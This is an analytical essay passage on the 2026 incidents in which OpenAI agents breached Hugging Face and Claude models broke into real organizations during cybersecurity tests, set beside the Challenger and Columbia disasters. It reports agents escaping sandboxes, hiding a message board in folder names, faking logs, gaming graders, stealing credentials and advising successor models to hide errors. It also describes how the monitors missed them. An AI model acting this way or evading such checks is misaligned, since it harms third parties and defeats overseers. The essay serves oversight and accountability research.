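| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Agents' logs, at the time; related signs from May | July 20 | Unknown, but by July 21 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | Unknown | August, day unknown | Unknown | US government on September 10 |
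| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Test transcripts, at the time | July 24 | Unknown | Irregular and affected organizations from July 27, the public on July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Test transcripts, at the time | August, day unknown | Unknown | Affected parties unknown, the public in September |
| Gemini test with Irregular (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |

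The column for decision-makers has the most gaps. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says when the people who authorize training or release first heard of an incident, and that date would be the most useful for showing structural secrecy.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test on agents, which are models that use software tools and work through long tasks on their own. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

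OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. From May 12, however, agents left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and the notes grew into a message board. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI lists three occasions before the breach when staff came across the board or its effects:

- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
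- On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognized that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the server out, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaws they had found, and told the software's maker the next day.

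OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8 agents set up a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that when staff repaired the server, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Responders had described the board in their June 27 findings, eight days before the server incident.

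This looks like a failed hand-off, and it mattered for the decision to restart. OpenAI had trained the research model while the earlier board was in use, and later found that data sharing among agents had risen sharply during part of that training. Repairing the server removed the old board but did not change the behavior the model had learned. A researcher who studies model behavior might have pointed this out, but the people handling the outage were looking for an intruder and a software flaw.

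OpenAI reported the flaw within a day to the company that could fix it, following an established routine among security teams. No such routine existed for reporting the agents' behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that behavior like this does not always fit its usual safety or security categories, and in August it was still adding a procedure for it to its incident plan.

The evidence does not prove structural secrecy. A finding existed, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of detection and response did not grasp it. "Not apparent" could mean that nobody told them, or that they received a report and missed its importance, as Aldrich did with the warning about ice. OpenAI does not say whether the team that saw the board in May reported it, who approved the restart on July 7, or which reporting line failed. It also does not say what top executives knew, including from employees' earlier emails to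 them.

The June alert differed because the on-call staff understood at least part of what was happening and judged that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI said more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". By OpenAI's dates, the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, but the company doesn't discuss whether that affected who was available to read them.

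### Nine days to recognize the breach

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. By the time it published a notice on July 16, it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's investigators had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an AI agent system was behind them, but could not identify the model.

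On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. By then OpenAI's servers had held records of the attack for six days.

OpenAI began investigating because of a separate alert on July 19 about unusual activity on its own network. Responders took about five and a half hours to begin shutting down the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. The two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

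OpenAI told the public on July 21, about a day after its staff understood the event. The long delays came earlier. The connection was discovered nine days after data was first stolen from Hugging Face and almost eight weeks after the message board was first seen.

### How 70,000 messages went unread

The main independent account of the board is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Over 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message.

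Nobody had a reason to look for a conversation between the agents, because they were working on separate tasks and OpenAI had not given them its official tool for collaborating. On the July board, the agents wrote messages as folder names on the package server. Software that detects known kinds of attack would not necessarily treat a new folder as a message.

OpenAI had a method that could have caught this, which uses other models to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Until the incident, OpenAI had focused this monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and had given less attention to research runs. It also ran these tests without the safeguards it applies to its public products. The security tools that did raise alerts monitored network traffic, accounts and whether the server was working, so responders could see signs of a problem in each alert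 but not the conversation that led to it.

The volume of messages is a poor excuse for not discovering the board. Reading all of them at one every ten seconds would have taken about 194 hours, but someone could have discovered the board by reading a small sample of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent wrote and did. Wijk and colleagues write that the tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the board were 4% of them, and a random sample of 75 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one from an agent on the board. The text was often hard to misread. For example, one transcript contains the exclamation "We've found other agents!"

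Understanding everything that happened was much harder. The three investigators examined about 1,300 very long transcripts, used around $400,000 in computing credit, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A company can therefore detect an incident like this quickly and still need weeks to explain it.

The agents worked for days on ways to make cheating look legitimate in their transcripts, because they expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up that check, and hardly anyone was reading the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, so a human reader would usually have found their plans stated openly.

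The accounts differ on how far the logs can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a command's output. The cases they noticed were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators differ from those logs.

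OpenAI identifies the people who responded to alerts, at least by role, but it names no team responsible for reading the transcripts or the board during the tests. Its plan to specify which teams must respond to such incidents suggests that responsibility had been unclear. The main failure in the attack itself was therefore that the logs went unread, and the failed hand-off of June and July made it more likely that they would stay unread.

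All of this relies heavily on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues say the period formally began on June 26, but almost every transcript they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident from the investigation. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not check its statements about what staff and leaders knew.

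### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The earliest of these runs dated from April.

Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. It notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. It could not reach one of the three organizations at first. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have found out about them without the review.

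In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, was connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the connection until the July review. The hand-off had failed before the tests started, because each company was missing information about the other's part of the work.

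Afterwards, no one read the logs. In one case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's own security system removed it after about an hour. One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems. People at Anthropic learned of the episode only in July.

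Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had built monitoring for its employees' use of coding agents, but that this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

Sampling would have worked far less well here than at OpenAI. Only six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and even a 10% sample only 47%. Checking a small sample is a good way to find something that one agent in 25 does, but a lab has to check nearly every run to catch something that happens in one run in 20,000.

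Anthropic's own search in July also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the search had overlooked. The set included a fourth incident, which had occurred about seven months earlier, in January, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

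Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the models to act as their developers intend. It said the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that the real systems were part of the exercise. In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Its researchers had since replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

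The July explanation was early and partly wrong, and Anthropic says it had limited its analysis in order to disclose quickly. That was reasonable, since the affected organizations needed to change their passwords more urgently than they needed a theory of the model's reasoning. Staff understood on July 24 that the break-ins had happened, but they took longer to understand why.

### The Medicare portal and the Gemini test

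In the portal case, OpenAI learned in August of access that had taken place on June 18, six to eleven weeks earlier. It reported the access to the government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days after finding out, depending on the day in August when it did. The same step took one day in the Hugging Face case. The dates suggest that OpenAI detected the access late and then disclosed it slowly, though a company may need some of that time to confirm what happened.

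They don't show whether the access left a log that nobody read or whether there was no monitoring. OpenAI's technical report of August 26 does not mention the portal. The company may not have known about it yet, or may have left the case out because the report was about Hugging Face.

Even less is known about the Gemini test. The incident happened in May but was not confirmed until September. If Google's staff knew in May, disclosure was slow. If they found out only after the other labs' announcements in July, the problem was more likely unread logs, as at Anthropic. Irregular was the contractor in both cases, but that alone does not show that the cause was the same or that Irregular knew in May.

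### New alarms and deadlines

OpenAI's August plan extends chain-of-thought monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, with the goal of covering all work in which a model uses tools. The monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

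The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. If the rule had applied to the alert of July 19, it would have required a pause about two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

The first known test came on September 20, when a model in training reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. For Hugging Face, 12 days had passed between the agents' first internet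 access in July and an understanding of what they had done.

OpenAI has also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but it makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it ran the test. People may also fail to stop a run after an alert. In June, they received one, investigated it and let the run continue.

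Anthropic's tests of its own monitors had more mixed results. Its new real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. But the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated this as true. Any system in which one model judges another by what it writes has this problem. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and it is making these warnings harder to dismiss.

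Anthropic's rules for outside testers address the misunderstanding with Irregular more directly. Testers must confirm before each evaluation that the environment has no unintended internet connection, and must state in the instructions which systems the model may touch. They must also monitor the run continuously and alert a person if the model goes outside those limits. Both companies can now check the same written limits instead of relying on assumptions about each other.

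OpenAI's November 18 paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, discusses the people who authorize a model's next step. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behavior during training and has introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. IT之家 reports that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

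The path from an alert to a decision-maker is less clearly defined. Business Today describes several automated layers: probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and actions, and investigative agents read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. This may be the only way to handle millions of transcripts, but each layer passes on a judgment, and a person may never see evidence that a layer has filtered out. At a higher level, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but this wording doesn't specify which findings the group has to see.

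In September, OpenAI adopted deadlines for reporting incidents to outsiders. Anthropic has said it will regularly publish findings about model behavior, with criteria for what it reports and when. Deadlines would help most in a case like the Medicare portal, where weeks may have passed between discovery and report. But a deadline that starts when staff recognize an incident would not have helped the organizations affected by Anthropic's January case, because for about seven months nobody at the company knew there was anything to report.

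## How can one tell a warning that never arrived from one that was overruled?

The dates of the 2026 incidents show how long some warnings took, but they seldom show why. An executive who acts late may have had no way of knowing about a danger, or may have had an email about it for months. To find out which, an investigator has to establish what each person received and did with it. There are five main possibilities.

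| What happened | Evidence that would show it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the sign | No log or test result from the time, although a later search or replay reveals the event | More monitoring and testing |
| Someone recorded it, but nobody understood it | A dated record, and no message from the time that treats it as a danger | Readers with the right expertise, who can compare records from several teams |
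| Someone understood it but did not pass it on | A message that describes the danger, nothing about it in the decision-makers' papers, and a rule or habit that explains the gap | A clear duty to report, and a second route to the top |
| Someone withheld it on purpose | Deleted passages, orders to keep quiet, or different versions for different readers | Penalties, protection for people who speak up, and outside access to the original records |
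| Decision-makers received it and went ahead | A reply or minutes that mention the danger and give a reason for continuing | A written record of who accepted the risk, and someone with the power to refuse |

Structural secrecy can explain why nobody understood a record, if the person who would have understood it worked in another unit. It can also explain why someone who saw a danger did not report it, but not why a warning was hidden or overruled.

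It is hard to tell whether someone neglected to pass on a warning or deliberately withheld it, because the decision-maker receives nothing either way. The difference is in how the people who had the warning behaved. Hiding something often takes effort, such as editing a report or telling colleagues not to write things down. The CIA's unsent message about a future 9/11 hijacker stayed in the agency's files under its own title, which is weak evidence of neglect rather than concealment.

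It can also be hard to tell whether a decision-maker rejected a warning or never took it in. An email in an inbox proves only that it arrived, so the reply is usually better evidence. A recipient who gives a reason for accepting the danger probably understood it, but if she answers some other question, the substance of the warning may have been lost before it reached her. During Columbia's last flight, Linda Ham asked who had a formal requirement for photographs, because the engineers' reasons for wanting them had not reached her. An employee who gets no reply may believe that management ignored her warning when nobody had read it.

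Press reports probably overstate how often leaders overrule warnings. An employee whose manager rejects a warning knows about it and may keep the email, which a reporter can later read. If nobody understood a warning sign at the time, no employee has a rejected warning to tell a reporter about.

### The emails to OpenAI's executives

On September 29, 2026, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the story, which DT Next also ran, the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the company could release the models on time. The reporters had seen these messages. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response to their concerns.

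An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company was committed to safety, took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said it continued to improve its security practices but recognized "a need to move faster". He also said the company had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

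If the report is accurate, the executives overruled this warning. The employees understood the problem and wrote directly to people senior enough to answer for the company. No layer of management summarized their concern, and no access rule blocked it. The executives continued because of the schedule, and nothing in the reported reply suggests that they had misunderstood. Structural secrecy therefore cannot be the main reason OpenAI did not improve its monitoring at that point. The internal channels that Pusateri mentioned would not have helped, since the warning had already reached the executives.

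Another former employee, Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, described similar priorities, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), the critic Gary Marcus called for OpenAI to replace its management and for the board to be liable if it did nothing.

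Overruling a warning can be justified, because executives at a large company hear many concerns and cannot stop work for each one. To judge this decision fairly, one would need to know what evidence the employees gave, how likely the executives thought an accident was, and what better monitoring would have cost. The Times described the emails without publishing them in full, and its main sources were anonymous. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as its story disclosed.

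The emails also concerned monitoring in general. The employees are not reported to have mentioned that agents were leaving notes for one another on a package server, which other staff noticed in May and June. Teams seem not to have shared that finding with one another. But by rejecting the general warning, the executives made it more likely that staff would miss specific ones later, because better monitoring of tests might have led someone to read the agents' messages.

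Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the emails went within the company. The Times did not name the executives who received them. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. Their account does not show whether any of the three saw the emails.

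It is also unknown whether the board or any safety committee saw them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter, former employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni address three bodies that oversee safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. If none of these bodies heard about the emails, the executives overruled the warning and it then failed to reach the people meant to check their judgment. If a committee saw the emails and agreed to continue, it shares responsibility with the executives. The emails' recipient lists and the committees' papers from those months would settle the question.

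AsiaOne reports that employees had earlier told the board about the risk of theft, so they had some way to reach the board. That does not show that directors knew about weak monitoring of tests.

A case in the same Times story looks much more like a lost warning. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, found a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. It sent a report through OpenAI's official bug-reporting program, where the report languished. Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, said it reached the right engineers only after he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the bug. A better reporting route was the right remedy here, because the people who could act did so once they knew.

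### What the board heard about ChatGPT

An older dispute at OpenAI concerns information that never reached the board. Helen Toner was one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that the directors had not known in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Fortune (2024) reported that she accused Altman of "withholding information, misrepresenting things" and sometimes lying to the board.

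OpenAI did not immediately comment. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board by then, said it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that he also cited an independent review of Altman's firing.

Toner repeated her account under oath in May 2026, in a video deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported Toner's explanation that she was used to the board not being well informed and had come to believe that Altman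 "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role."

The two directors agree that the board did not know, but the reason is harder to establish. Directors who don't know about a launch cannot ask about its risks, though a launch is not itself a warning. Toner in effect describes deliberate withholding. A more innocent explanation is that staff thought the launch was too minor to need the board's attention. OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly, and hardly anyone foresaw its success. A written rule about what had to go to the board, or messages about whether to tell it, would help decide between these explanations.

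Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. A missing reporting rule can explain why directors weren't told something, but it can't easily explain inaccurate information. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

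At the trial, Altman said he disagreed with former colleagues who had testified that he lied to or misled them, The Mendocino Voice reported. Asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. Toner has an interest in defending her vote to fire him, and Musk's lawyers called Zilis as a witness. Their testimony is good evidence that the board was uninformed in 2022 but weaker evidence of why, and it does not show what OpenAI's current board hears.

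### Who knew what before Challenger

Accounts of the Challenger disaster differ on whether warnings failed to arrive or managers rejected them. The presidential commission led by William Rogers stressed failures of communication, and found that the officials who decided to launch were unaware of the O-ring problems and the engineers' opposition. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall center, the commission also concluded that lower-level managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the booster joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell senior shuttle officials or to act promptly. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer, put more weight on the managers' choice. In his account, they had known of the problem and launched against their engineers' advice.

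Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rooted in NASA's structure and culture, and that nobody had committed misconduct. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

For the night before the launch, the evidence from inside Thiokol favors Boisjoly's view that his warning was overruled. The managers who reversed the company's recommendation were in the room with him and heard his full argument, although Vaughan can explain why they found it weak.

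Stanley Reinartz's decision not to take Thiokol's objection higher is harder to classify. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that he may have violated NASA's policy on readiness reviews by not reporting the teleconference. But he told the head of his own center about the concern and later openly admitted his choice. It seems more likely that he understood the warning and thought the matter was closed than that he meant to conceal it.

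The years before the launch raise a separate question. When Rogers asked Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, whom he had told about the O-ring problems, Mulloy answered, "Everyone, sir." The Commission found this answer disturbing because the problems did not appear in the several inches of paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

The House committee came closer to Mulloy's view. It agreed that Marshall should have reported the engineers' concerns about the cold. But it wrote that NASA staff had presented information about the faulty joints to all levels of shuttle management, including in at least one detailed briefing at headquarters. In its view, the fundamental problem was years of poor technical decisions by top people at NASA and its contractors.

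This seriously challenges an explanation based on missing information, but it challenges Vaughan's less, because she also says that everyone knew about the damage. The committee wrote that the technical managers "failed to understand or fully accept" how serious it was, which describes two different failures. A manager who doesn't understand a danger needs better information or expertise, while one who understands it but won't accept it has overruled the warning.

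Vaughan's evidence suggests that the top managers mostly did not understand. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued over thick packages of charts for a day, but the top level got only two pages and ten minutes. The House committee found a similar weakness, though its concern was that NASA was circulating too much information, with little to show what mattered.

There was also less disagreement to report in those years than the Commission implied. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier assessments that called the damage an acceptable risk. Of the 15 working engineers on the final teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Their testimony fairly represented their objections that night, but it made engineers and managers seem more at odds in the previous years than they had been.

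The Commission blamed individuals as well as the system around them. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), it criticized Mulloy especially harshly and faulted managers for letting problems go uncorrected within an unresponsive bureaucracy.

### Do structural explanations excuse leaders?

One objection to Vaughan's approach is that a leader who did not receive a warning could often have asked for one. Jesse Moore or Arnold Aldrich could have asked Thiokol's engineers what worried them about the cold. If investigators attribute the silence to structure, they may excuse people whose job included finding out. An executive might prefer to hear little so that he can later say truthfully that nobody told him.

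The objection is strongest when leaders had a reason to ask. Aldrich had heard Rockwell's concern about ice on the launch pad, and the House committee called his decision to launch anyway imprudent. The objection is weaker when nothing prompted them to ask, since no executive can interview every engineer about every part.

Vaughan's approach does not have to excuse leaders, because they decide which units report to whom, what counts as an anomaly and how much time a review gets. They also set the deadlines that make people reluctant to raise problems. In NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), an account of Vaughan's work traces both shuttle disasters to past decisions by politicians and by NASA's managers and engineers. On this view, leaders who did not ignore a particular warning may still be responsible for the arrangements that kept it from reaching them.

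How responsible a leader is depends on what the leader could change and already knew. Aldrich did not invent NASA's system of reviews, and Congress and the White House set the agency's budget. But in April 1986 he described to the Presidential Commission five communication or organization failures that had affected the launch decision, four of them related to the safety program. NASA's leaders had therefore been told how warnings got lost. Yet when foam struck Columbia almost seventeen years later, the agency's safety staff still could not run their own tests to challenge the belief that the strike was harmless.

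## Can safety evaluators judge a model when they see only part of the evidence?

An AI evaluator who receives a finished model can run her own tests, which NASA's safety staff could not. She can set the model tasks, record what it does and try to provoke bad behavior. But she won't learn from these tests what the company rewarded during training, what earlier versions did, or how engineers have used the model inside the company. That information is in the company's records and its employees' memories, and the company decides how much of it she gets.

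### What a test of the final checkpoint misses

Until recently, outside groups often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research, an organization that studies whether models deceive their developers, lists three limits of this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do serious damage during internal deployment, long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and its response to problems as on the model. And models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently.

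Evaluation awareness can make misbehavior much harder to detect. Suppose a model would misbehave in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks. If it can't tell tests from real work, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 63% chance of catching it at least once. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, her chance falls to about 10%. She would need roughly 10,000 tests to get back to 63%, but she couldn't tell that from clean results alone.

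OpenAI's practice was somewhat broader than Apollo's description. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Those tests still took place before a deployment. OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a test tied to release might not have covered it.

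Earlier checkpoints can show when a behavior appeared and whether later training removed it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found its model GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users. If a final version had stopped doing this, an evaluator who saw only that version would have had no reason to look for it. Evaluators also can't see trends in a single version. Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions over the course of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results.

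Training data and rewards help an evaluator interpret a good score. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist being shut down. He argued that outsiders need the training data to tell whether a company trained a model to do well on the shutdown test. Without it, they can't distinguish a model that has learned to accept shutdown from one that has only learned to pass the test.

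Monitoring records cover what a model did outside of tests, but an evaluator also has to know what the monitors could miss. Between July 21 and August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Anyone who read only the alerts could have mistaken a gap in the records for good behavior. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

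How much harm a model's bad tendency could do depends on how the company uses the model internally. For example, a model that edits training code can affect its successors in ways that one drafting emails mostly cannot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies report which tasks they give their internal models, how long the models work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

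Engineers can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. "They tell you what you're missing," said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Emilio Segrè similarly discovered the danger at Oak Ridge by talking to workers.

In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), these kinds of evidence support four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors:

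- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Someone with only the finished model can test the claim about strong tests and part of the claim about detection. Settling the other two claims requires records or witnesses, because they are about the past.

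More access would not necessarily have prevented the incidents of 2026. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have averted the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board in May and June, and responders let a test continue after an alert. An outsider would have had to notice more in the board than the staff did and then persuade someone to stop the tests. Apollo also has an interest in whether outside access is seen as effective, since it does this kind of work.

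### The argument against secret development

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a post titled *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kokotajlo argued in part that secret development leaves too few people able to spot a company's errors.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), explains why a company might drift into this position. A company has its best models before the public does. These models can do some of the work of AI researchers, whose labor is scarce and expensive, so using them internally may put the company further ahead of its rivals. It then has less reason to release the models and more reason to keep quiet about them. Its employees may also be using models with fewer safeguards than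 public ones and more access to the company's systems. If one of these models were scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), it could be helping with the research meant to catch it.

The more people who look for hazards, the more likely it is that someone notices one. Outsiders also add variety, which helps because even a thousand employees who use the same tests and work to the same deadline may all miss the same hazard.

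Stix and colleagues acknowledged that, when they wrote, there was no public evidence either way on whether companies used internal models with little scrutiny. The incidents of 2026 provided some, because OpenAI had tested an unreleased model with some safeguards off and hardly anyone reading the transcripts. But that was a test, so it is weaker evidence of how carefully companies watch the models their engineers use every day.

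The usual replies to Kokotajlo's argument are that disclosure could leak secrets to rivals and push companies to race each other. A company that describes how it uses its models may reveal methods that rivals can copy, and rivals can infer from a figure for its computing power that a new training run has begun. If one company discloses that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, get around those safeguards.

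They think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the rest to regulators or trusted reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Stix and colleagues also recommend that before companies start using an internal model, they tell cleared staff and relevant government agencies, rather than the public, what it can do and how they have made it safe.

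Confidential disclosure is a good answer to the worry about races, because rivals cannot react to a figure they never see. It answers Kokotajlo less well, because it adds only a handful of readers, while publication would let any researcher in the field look for mistakes. Charnock and colleagues also concede that even with confidentiality, companies have a motive for secrecy because a regulator may dislike what it reads.

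Reviewers can also leak confidential information. METR works with several competing labs, which makes it an attractive target. It disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions including security tests at least once a year and regular reviews of who has access.

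METR's embedded team at Anthropic is cut off from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The restriction protects Anthropic's secrets, but it could also keep evidence of risk divided, which is the problem evaluators are there to solve. If the team noticed a faint warning sign at Anthropic and METR colleagues noticed the same sign at OpenAI, the two groups might not be free to tell each other.

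### METR's review of four companies

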